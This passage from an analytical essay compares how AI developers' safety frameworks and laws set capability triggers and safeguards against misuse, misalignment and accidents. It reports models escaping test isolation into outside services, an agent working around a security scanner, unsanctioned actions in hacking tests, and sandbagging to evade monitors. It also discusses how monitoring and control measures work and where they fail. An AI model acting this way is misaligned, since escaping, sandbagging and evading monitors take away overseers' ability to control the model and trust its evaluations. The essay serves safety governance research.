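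Each category has two thresholds. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards before it deploys a High model, and security controls while it develops one. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In all three categories, the guideline is to halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

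OpenAI explains that its thresholds describe things a system might help someone do or might do on its own, so they are meant to cover both misuse and misalignment. The individual thresholds do not cover the two evenly. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from rising as AI improves. Against a baseline of current tools, a model slightly better than its rivals would add little and might never count as dangerous, however much information about pathogens it could provide. A model can cross the Critical threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, with no human intervention, by using connected equipment to complete the whole production of a biological threat.

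OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds do not mention a user. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. To explain why the High level matters, OpenAI mentions both malicious attackers and a model that might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

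OpenAI's High cybersecurity level triggers safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI requires the misuse safeguards before it releases the model to outsiders, and the misalignment safeguards before it uses the model internally on a large scale. Each set applies to the use in which OpenAI expects that threat to matter.

The other categories offer less of a hedge. The High level for biology and chemistry requires security controls and safeguards against misuse, but none against misalignment, and the High level for self-improvement requires only security controls. OpenAI suggests a partial remedy in the framework's list of "research categories", which it is studying but does not yet track in the same way. If a model could carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction, and was High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI might require a report on safeguards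 against misalignment. This is weaker than the requirement for cybersecurity because OpenAI describes it only as a potential response. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, praises its prominent treatment of misalignment during internal use but calls the framework "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". One reason is that OpenAI mostly doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the commitment requires little of it.

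OpenAI's research categories contain some of its most neutral wording about intent. They define autonomous replication as the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". This is as open about intent as Anthropic's "either deliberately or inadvertently", but a research category has no High or Critical level and triggers no safeguards. The first version of OpenAI's framework included autonomous replication in a tracked category called model autonomy, and OpenAI moved it because the threat was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that prompts further testing, having decided that the ability, at the level first set, did not warrant stronger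 safeguards. Both companies had tried a trigger that applied whether the intent came from a person or the model, and found it hard to say how much of the ability would be dangerous.

The framework treats propensity mainly as something that could make other evidence unreliable. Two research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, refer to a model's "ability and propensity". If a model sandbags, OpenAI would either find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do. Good behaviour does not lower a capability threshold, although it can count as evidence that the safeguards against misalignment are sufficient.

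A further clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. This clause is narrower than Anthropic's general refusal to commit unilaterally, but it too makes precautions depend partly on what competitors do.

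### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, still under the existing framework.

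The new version does not appear to have been published by early December, so the April 2025 wording is still the one to compare. OpenAI has given some idea of what will change. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) commits the company to bringing monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to taking better account of the environments in which models operate. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The company was still working on a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out precautions by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal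 use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

One of the interim rules has a trigger that combines capability with access to tools. OpenAI requires its new monitoring when a model at least as capable as Sol has tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. Sol is an earlier model that the company had rated High for cybersecurity. Once OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Comparing models with Sol lets OpenAI avoid defining a dangerous ability in the abstract, but it also makes the rule hard for outsiders to apply, since only OpenAI can say with authority which of its unreleased models match Sol.

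### Google DeepMind's separate levels

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sorts its thresholds, called critical capability levels, by pathway. The levels for misuse cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, and they generally depend on how much additional harm the model could lead people to cause. The levels for misalignment concern what the company calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the lower of these if it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without further precautions Google DeepMind could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

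This wording assumes misalignment but describes an ability. A model with no inclination to escape control would still reach the level if it had the necessary awareness and stealth. Testers can therefore apply a trigger for one pathway without determining what the model wants, although the company must still decide which pathway it is guarding against.

Separate levels let each precaution fit its threat, which is the reason Shah and colleagues gave for sorting risks by intent. But some skills serve several pathways. Under this scheme, the ability to break into networks counts towards misuse, although a model trying to escape would need it too. Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research. Version 3 of its framework treats models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI development as dangerous both if people misuse them and if they act without direction, and requires attention to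 both.

### Laws that leave the thresholds to companies

The European Union and California have rules that depend heavily on capability, but neither sets the level of hacking or weapons skill that triggers precautions. Both start with computing power, a rough proxy for capability that a regulator can check before anyone tests the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must then define their own thresholds.

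The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025 is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists sources of systemic risk under capabilities, propensities and affordances. The capabilities include offensive hacking and evading human oversight. The propensities include deception, resisting changes to the model's goals, and unreliability. The affordances include access to tools, the strength of human oversight and the way the developer releases the model. Companies that sign the code have to consider all of these when they analyse risk.

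The code requires signatories to set thresholds by defining measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. They may add propensities, estimates of risk or other measures. A company could define a tier by a model's hacking skill, with or without a demonstrated tendency to exceed its permissions, but not by that tendency alone. Signatories must always assess four kinds of risk: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

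SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcome and by what the model does. The outcome is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which the model materially contributes. The model must also have done one of three things: (1) given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or (3) evaded the control of its developer or user.

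Under the oversight condition, a model that attacked many hospitals on its own and caused more than $1 billion in damage would fall within the definition whether a criminal had started it, it had exceeded its task, or a misconfigured test had let it out. Oddly, the same attack might fall outside the definition if a criminal had supervised every step. The comparison to murder and theft also partly brings back the question of intent, which a rule about conduct could have avoided, because those crimes depend on a person's state of mind.

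SB 53 requires large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a framework that explains their capability thresholds and the precautions they take. These developers must also address catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law works by making a company's own triggers public and holding the company to them, so a company that chose undemanding thresholds could still comply.

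OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* turns these requirements into company policy. It uses the legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which is far lower than the thousands of casualties in the *Preparedness Framework*. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025. The company thinks monitoring after release is a better defence against manipulation than testing before it, since many of the harms depend on how people use the model in campaigns.

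For loss of control, OpenAI has three tiers, which it calls exploratory except for the risks of AI self-improvement. A model in the middle tier does sustained work at about the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. One example is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". Like Google DeepMind's levels for instrumental reasoning, this tier addresses misalignment but is defined by what the model could do. OpenAI uses the tiers to help judge the risk that remains after safeguards, so reaching one does not by itself halt a release.

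### The triggers compared

The table groups the thresholds by wording and lists the threats that the matching precautions address. "Thieves" means anyone who might steal a model's weights.

| Rule | What sets it off | Wording | Threats that the precautions address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known and novel weapons | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Tied to misuse | Users and thieves |
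| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Heavy reliance, wide access and a moderate capacity for subterfuge | Tied to use; open about who or what directs the sabotage | The model |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replacing its researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Neutral | Users, thieves, insiders and the model |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Help for novices with known threats | Tied to misuse | Users and thieves |
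| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help for an expert with a new threat, or production without human intervention | Partly tied to misuse, partly neutral | All, through a halt until standards exist |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Neutral | Users on release, the model in large-scale internal use, and thieves |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | A research assistant's worth of help for every researcher | Neutral | Thieves |
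| OpenAI, cybersecurity and self-improvement, Critical | Attacks on hardened systems from a general goal, or fully automated AI research | Neutral | All, through a halt until standards exist |
| Google DeepMind, weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Additional harm that people could cause | Tied to misuse | Users and thieves |
| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning | Awareness and stealth enough to undermine control | Tied to misalignment | The model |
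| Google DeepMind, AI research | Greatly accelerating or automating AI development | Neutral | Users, thieves and the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers that each company defines by capability, with propensity optional | Depends on the company | Misuse and loss of control |
| SB 53 | Capability thresholds that each company defines | Depends on the company | Help with weapons, unsupervised crimes and loss of control |

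The neutral thresholds mostly cover hacking and AI research, skills that a model could plausibly use for its own ends as readily as a person could. For weapons, companies mostly have in mind a person who lacks expertise. Observer B from the earlier example, who worries mainly about the model itself, would get some protection from OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity but little from its High threshold for biology, because the safeguards required there address misuse by users and theft of the model.

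The company thresholds barely address accidents. OpenAI plans safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, which it calls "two of the main ways" risks can come about, but it has no comparable set for a model that makes mistakes. The EU code comes closer by listing unreliability among the propensities that companies must consider. Its tiers must still be based on capability, however, so they would miss accidents that require no dangerous capability.

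## Whether one set of safeguards covers all three pathways

A trigger that does not mention intent is a hedge only if the precautions it sets off work whatever causes the harm. Developers do not usually organise their precautions that way. The appendix to OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, has one list of safeguards against malicious users, another against misaligned models, and a third of security controls. Only the heading for the security controls does not name a particular source of harm.

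The table compares eight common safeguards, assuming the developer runs the model on computers it controls. "Partly" means a safeguard blocks some important routes to harm but not others.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Misalignment | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting permissions | Partly: a hijacked agent can do less | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to halt and undo | Yes, once someone notices | Yes, once someone notices | Yes, if stopping is itself safe |
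| Securing model weights | Partly: stops thieves but not customers | Partly: stops a model copying itself out | Hardly: prevents careless leaks |
| Isolating training and test environments | Hardly: restrains insiders | Yes | Yes |
| Vetting users | Yes | No | Hardly: may screen out careless users |
| Refusals and misuse classifiers | Yes | Hardly: may catch a stray attack | No |
| Alignment training | Partly: a thief can undo it | Yes | Partly: a model may learn to ask first |

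### What each safeguard covers

Permission limits, monitoring, and the ability to halt a system and undo its actions protect against all three pathways because they act on what the system does, whatever the reason. An agent without access to a bank account cannot send a payment from it, whether a criminal's web page told it to, it saw payment as the quickest way to finish its task, or it misread an invoice. The protection is weakest against misuse, because criminals can run an agent on their own machines and give it whatever permissions they like there.

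Monitoring means that people or software review what a model does, and sometimes the reasoning it writes out, for signs of harm. The signs differ by pathway. A model helping a criminal does what its user asked, so the monitor has to judge the request. A misaligned model departs from the request, so the monitor has to compare the request with the action. In an accident, the request and the action may both look harmless until the effect becomes visible. One system can watch for all three pathways, but a developer that expects only criminal misuse may not design it to do so.

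Harmful conduct can also be hard to detect from any single step. In July 2026, OpenAI described how a new model built for long tasks worked around a security scanner. The model openly described the workaround to its user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions.

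Operators can halt a model without knowing why it is misbehaving. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that covers every research job in which a model produces output. It stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself fails. However, the system cannot stop stolen copies, and halting a model does not undo damage already done. Technicians can restore a deleted database from a backup, but they cannot retrieve patient records that a criminal has already copied. Stopping also adds a danger in some accidents, because an agent halted halfway through rerouting a power supply may leave the grid worse off than if it had finished.

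Securing the weights, the clearest example of a shared safeguard in the argument for triggers, mainly addresses misuse and misalignment. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that once AI could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic levels, developers should be able to stop insiders and outsiders, whether human or AI, from stealing their critical software. This would guard against thieves and against a model that tries to escape. It would not stop a customer from misusing the model through the company's own website, or a model from doing harm without escaping. It helps with accidents only by making it harder for an employee to publish the weights by mistake.

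Isolation, which cuts a training or test environment off from outside systems, mainly addresses misalignment and accident. It holds back a model that tries to reach other networks, and it protects a real hospital when testers have set up a mock target carelessly. OpenAI now designs its isolation so that a breach of one job or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet. Customers never enter these environments, so the only misuse that isolation affects is misuse by insiders.

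The remaining safeguards each address mainly one pathway. Vetting provides information only about the user. Refusals apply only to harmful requests. Misuse classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's outputs, are designed to catch malicious users, though they might happen to catch a model writing an attack that nobody requested. Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. That includes turning criminals away, so the training overlaps with refusals, and someone who steals the weights can undo both. It may also prevent some accidents, if the model learns to check with a person before it deletes anything, but it cannot give a power-grid agent missing information, such as the fact that a line needs maintenance.

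### When each pathway opens

Outsiders normally cannot misuse a model until it is released, stolen or leaked, though insiders can start sooner. A model that is misaligned or makes mistakes can do damage as soon as it has tools, and developers give models tools during training. A company that checks a capability threshold only before release may therefore check in time for most misuse but too late for misalignment and accidents.

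This happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models got past their isolation and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services. According to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a check before release would never have applied to it.

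A check before internal use might not have applied either, since OpenAI's 2025 framework ties its safeguards against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment, and a model under test has not reached that stage. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had already called the governance of AI used inside the companies that build it a critical blind spot.

Testing sooner does not fully solve the problem, because harm can occur during the test itself. To find out whether a model has crossed a hacking threshold, testers have to let it hack as well as it can. If isolation is required only after the result comes in, it comes too late. A developer has to decide on isolation before the test, based on earlier models' results or a forecast. OpenAI's interim rule for models at least as capable as Sol works roughly this way. OpenAI's proposed safety documentation for training runs would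 also move the decision ahead of the harm.

### OpenAI's three stages

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company changes its mix of safeguards as a model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. At each stage, OpenAI combines alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm, reduce it or raise the alarm. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

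During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. 日本時事新聞 gives three reasons for these strict measures. The models have not finished the training and checks required for release. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

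Monitoring has already made up for a failure of isolation. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a gap in its environment's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. Control Room's 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so a faster switch does not shorten the time people take to decide.

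Staff then begin to use the model for their ordinary work. It can now reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI regards as a large increase in danger. The model is mostly no longer isolated, because it could not help with the company's work if it were. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI instead tests whether the model gets round security restrictions, replays past coding sessions to see how it tends to behave, and applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it will use for the public release. The company also monitors all use of the model, paying particular attention to leaks of confidential data. It adopted this approach partly because the July incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

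After release, the number of users and tasks rises sharply, and some users want to do harm. OpenAI relies mainly on alignment, classifiers and investigations after the fact, which can combine evidence from several accounts. Outside testers examine its most capable models, and it restricts some abilities to vetted users through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences.

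Going by the table, the earlier stages rely more on safeguards that several pathways share, and the later stages more on safeguards that suit one. While OpenAI controls a model's surroundings, it can isolate the model without deciding whether the danger is misalignment or an accident. Once the public has access, OpenAI needs classifiers to guard against criminals and alignment to guard against the model itself. The hedge over intent is therefore weakest when the most people can use the model. Monitoring continues throughout, though after release it covers most uses but not all. The document is OpenAI's description of its own practice, so it is better evidence of which safeguards the company relies on than of how well they work.

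The stages also depend more on a system's affordances than on its capability, and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems likewise depends partly on affordances. A capability trigger can determine how strict each stage should be, but it cannot replace the reviews between stages.

### The two observers disagree

The observers agreed about a shared safeguard, but they disagree about most safeguards that cover only one pathway. A misuse-only safeguard that removes 80% of misuse risk is worth 24 units to Observer A, who worries mainly about criminals, and 4 to Observer B, who worries mainly about the model. If it costs 10 units, only A wants it.

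The table shows the same comparison for each pathway when a model is above the threshold. Each safeguard listed costs 10 units and removes 80% of the risk it addresses.

| Safeguard | Worth to A | Worth to B | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all pathways | 29.6 | 29.6 | Both |
| Misuse only | 24.0 | 4.0 | A |
| Misalignment only | 1.6 | 24.0 | B |
| Accident only | 4.0 | 1.6 | Neither |

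A safeguard specific to one pathway is worthwhile only if the chance of an attempt or slip on that pathway alone exceeds 0.125, whereas a shared safeguard needs only the combined chance across all three to exceed that figure. With specific safeguards, the observers again have to argue about the source of the threat, which the trigger was meant to make unnecessary. They can also both reject protection against accidents, even though a shared safeguard that included accidents would be well worth adopting.

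They could compromise by adopting the misuse and misalignment safeguards together for 20 units. The pair is worth 25.6 to A and 28 to B, so both would prefer it to nothing. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, for which a single Critical rating led to work on both cyber abuse and alignment. But A would still rather drop the misalignment safeguards, and B the misuse safeguards, so the compromise is fragile when money or time runs short.

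Someone who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right would average their estimates, valuing the misuse safeguard at 14 units and the misalignment safeguard at 12.8, and would choose both without any bargaining. Uncertainty about intent, but not confident disagreement about it, can therefore justify two specific safeguards that together take more resources than one shared safeguard.

A and B would agree if the shared safeguard were strong enough. If it had already removed 80% of the risk on every pathway, the misuse-only safeguard would be worth only 4.8 units to A and 0.8 to B, and neither would add it. But the safeguards in the first table are weaker than this against customers of a public product. If the shared safeguard removed only 30% of misuse risk, the misuse-only safeguard would be worth 16.8 units to A and 2.8 to B, so A would add it and B would not.

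A and B can both want a shared safeguard but disagree about when to start it. Suppose half of the misalignment and accident risk arises before release and all of the misuse risk arises after it. Starting the safeguard at release is then worth 26.8 units to A and 16.8 to B, so both still want it. Starting it in training would add 2.8 units for A and 12.8 for B. If the earlier start costs an extra 5 units, B will support it and A will oppose it.

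### Safeguards that work against each other

A developer with a limited budget may put its effort into the wrong pathway, and some safeguards also make another pathway worse. Training a model to refuse more requests, a common response to a dangerous capability, does nothing about unauthorised action. The model that got round the security scanner, for example, had not been asked to attack anything. Refusals can also block legitimate users, and OpenAI accepts that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse in cybersecurity without severely hurting defensive work. A developer could turn away the hospital technician and still have a model that breaks into networks to get past obstacles.

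Developers often vet defenders and relax the rules for those who pass, so that safeguards don't hinder their work. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the classifiers that guard against weapons misuse. This is reasonable if the concern is that the user might misuse the model. But a trustworthy user's model can exceed its instructions or make a mistake as easily as anyone else's, and removing the classifiers removes one chance to catch an unintended attack. The models that reached Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards for the developer's own testers, who are among the most trusted users. Vetting is therefore a good reason to relax refusals, but not to relax monitoring or widen permissions.

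Obedience is harder to get right. A model that follows its instructions strictly is less likely to act on someone's network without permission, but it is also more useful to a criminal who gives clear instructions. Training the model to override its user whenever it suspects harm makes it less useful to the criminal, but also teaches it to act against instructions on its own judgement, which may be wrong. Developers can aim for a middle course by training the model to decline and stop rather than intervene. They still have to choose how suspicious to make it, and the right amount depends on whether the people giving the instructions or the model itself poses the greater risk.

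## How well capability and propensity can each be measured

If testers could reliably measure how a model tends to behave, it would be easier to choose how suspicious to make it. The second premise of the argument for capability triggers is that testers cannot measure this tendency well, and that it is easier to find out what a model can do. Evidence from 2026 supports the premise for some capabilities, especially hacking. It also suggests that testers sometimes need to know a model's propensities before they can interpret its capability scores.

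### What a capability test establishes

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a particular computer each time it tries. A tester who gives it one attempt will almost certainly record a failure, while an attacker who gives it 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting in at least once. Extra attempts are the simplest kind of elicitation. Testers also write better prompts, supply tools for running code, let several copies of a model divide the work, and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. They cannot try everything that a determined user might try later, so a test gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

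Sometimes a capability goes unmeasured because nobody has thought of a test for it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. This ability matters because developers read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Nobody knew Gemini 3.1 Pro had so much of it when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

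A developer that wants to leave precautions off needs an upper bound on the model's capability, which is much harder to get. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to find one for Claude Mythos 5 by giving the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR concluded that it would have to write more hard tasks to set an upper bound. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the scores, which fitted the trend from earlier models, on a little private information from Anthropic, and on some poor choices the model had made about which measures of success to pursue.

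Trials with human participants come closer to real misuse, but their results can be hard to interpret. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one such trial from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the reports they produced would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so better tools might have raised the scores.

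### Acting on a capability that nobody can rule out

Because tests leave this gap, developers often act before they have proof that a model has reached a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model had reached its weapons threshold. OpenAI did much the same in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity.

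Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover almost any capability, so a developer has to decide how likely a capability must be before acting on it. In the earlier example, the shared safeguard cost 10 units and averted 29.6 units of loss above the threshold but only 0.3 below it. It is worth adopting once the chance that the model is above the threshold passes 33%. If the harm were ten times as large, that figure would fall to 2.4%. For catastrophes, acting on a capability that nobody can rule out is therefore close to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, but for smaller harms it can be too cautious.

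The phrase also determines who has to supply the evidence. Testers cannot run the full weapons experiment, so if a developer requires proof that its model has crossed the threshold, it can always point to an untested step. If it requires proof that the model has not crossed it, it must show that some necessary step is still out of reach. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but he asks what higher number would have changed the decision. He thinks the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", although he considers most of the resulting decisions good.

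### When the tests run out

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

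The estimate was so uncertain because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks, so few were hard enough to be informative. For many of the longest tasks, METR had also guessed how long a person would need instead of timing someone.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reports. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

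This kind of work is harder to grade as well as harder to do. A program can check whether an exploit works, but METR's researchers had to score each proposed evaluation themselves. The premise that capability is easy to measure therefore holds best for hacking and least well for research judgement.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed, which is hard to measure. Mowshowitz reports that METR put the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes 2, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the company has crossed the threshold. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes even the time AI saves difficult to measure.

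METR and Anthropic read the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had shared a private version of its report and extensive other data, so lack of access is unlikely to explain the difference. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary with the same name as its subject, notes that the company still rated the risk as low but with less conviction, because models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

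### Why sandbagging brings intent back

A low score on a capability test is evidence of low capability only if the model was trying to do well. A model that expected a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining would have a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Capability triggers are supposed to work without anyone knowing a model's aims, but testers need some idea of those aims to interpret a low score.

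Suppose Observers A and B both start with a 60% chance that a new model is above the threshold. A model above the threshold scores high 90% of the time if it tries, and always scores low if it sandbags. A model below the threshold scores high 5% of the time. A thinks an above-threshold model has a 2% chance of sandbagging, and B thinks 30%, the same figures they gave earlier for the chance of a misaligned attempt. The table shows what each observer concludes and what the shared safeguard is then worth to them.

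| Test result | A: chance the model is above the threshold | B: chance the model is above the threshold | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 96% | 95% | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Low score | 16% | 37% | 4.9 | 11.1 |

The safeguard costs 10 units, so both want it after a high score, but only B wants it after a low score. The table probably understates B's worry, because a model that hides its abilities is also more likely to use them against its developer.

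OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes adversarial tests in which the company told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors. Astra was able to underperform in evaluations without being detected. Because it was acting on these instructions, the result shows that Astra can sandbag but is not evidence that it did so in its real capability tests. Sandbagging also cannot explain Astra's Critical rating, because underperformance only lowers a score. OpenAI saw no sign of a model concealing its reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the danger may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

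Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model as they stood in mid-July. Its case on misalignment begins with the claim that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", where a covert capability is the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Many of the later claims depend on this one. If a model could not hide severe misbehaviour, and nobody has seen any, there is probably little of it.

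The inference is sound only if the first claim is true, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. It also accepts that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. A test for covert capabilities is itself a capability test, so a model might sandbag on it.

The claim may also be going out of date. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor therefore has less to read, whatever the model is doing.

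Testers have partial remedies. They can compare a score with the trend from earlier models, as METR did with Mythos 5, and investigate further if the score falls well short. They can train the model on good examples of the task, which may bring out an ability it was withholding. Lindsey wants to improve methods that inspect a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, so that testers rely less on what it writes. Google now includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance among the weapons tests in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

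### Counting bad behaviour

Testers measure propensity by putting a model in situations where it could misbehave and counting how often it does. They also run audits, which search more broadly for problems that nobody has defined in advance. An auditor may hold long conversations with the model or review records of its past work.

Counting how often a model does something measures its propensity reasonably well when the behaviour is common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking skills with the internet deliberately switched on. The underlying rate in those conditions was probably between 11% and 35%. If all 43 runs had been clean, the testers could have been 95% confident only that the rate was below about 7%. As a rule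 of thumb, n clean runs rule out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence.

Showing that a behaviour is rare enough can take an impractical number of tests. Suppose people will use a model a million times, and its developer wants at most a 1% chance that it attempts something disastrous even once. The chance per use would have to be no more than about one in 100 million, and showing this by testing would take about 300 million runs with no such attempt. Those runs would also have to resemble real use, because adding more runs does not make up for unrealistic tests.

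Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of models entering real outside systems, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But the scan was designed to find internet access, so it could easily have missed misbehaviour that did not need it.

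Tests of capability and propensity both cover only some situations. A single success shows that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but no number of runs in which it doesn't do so can show that it never will.

### Models that recognise a test

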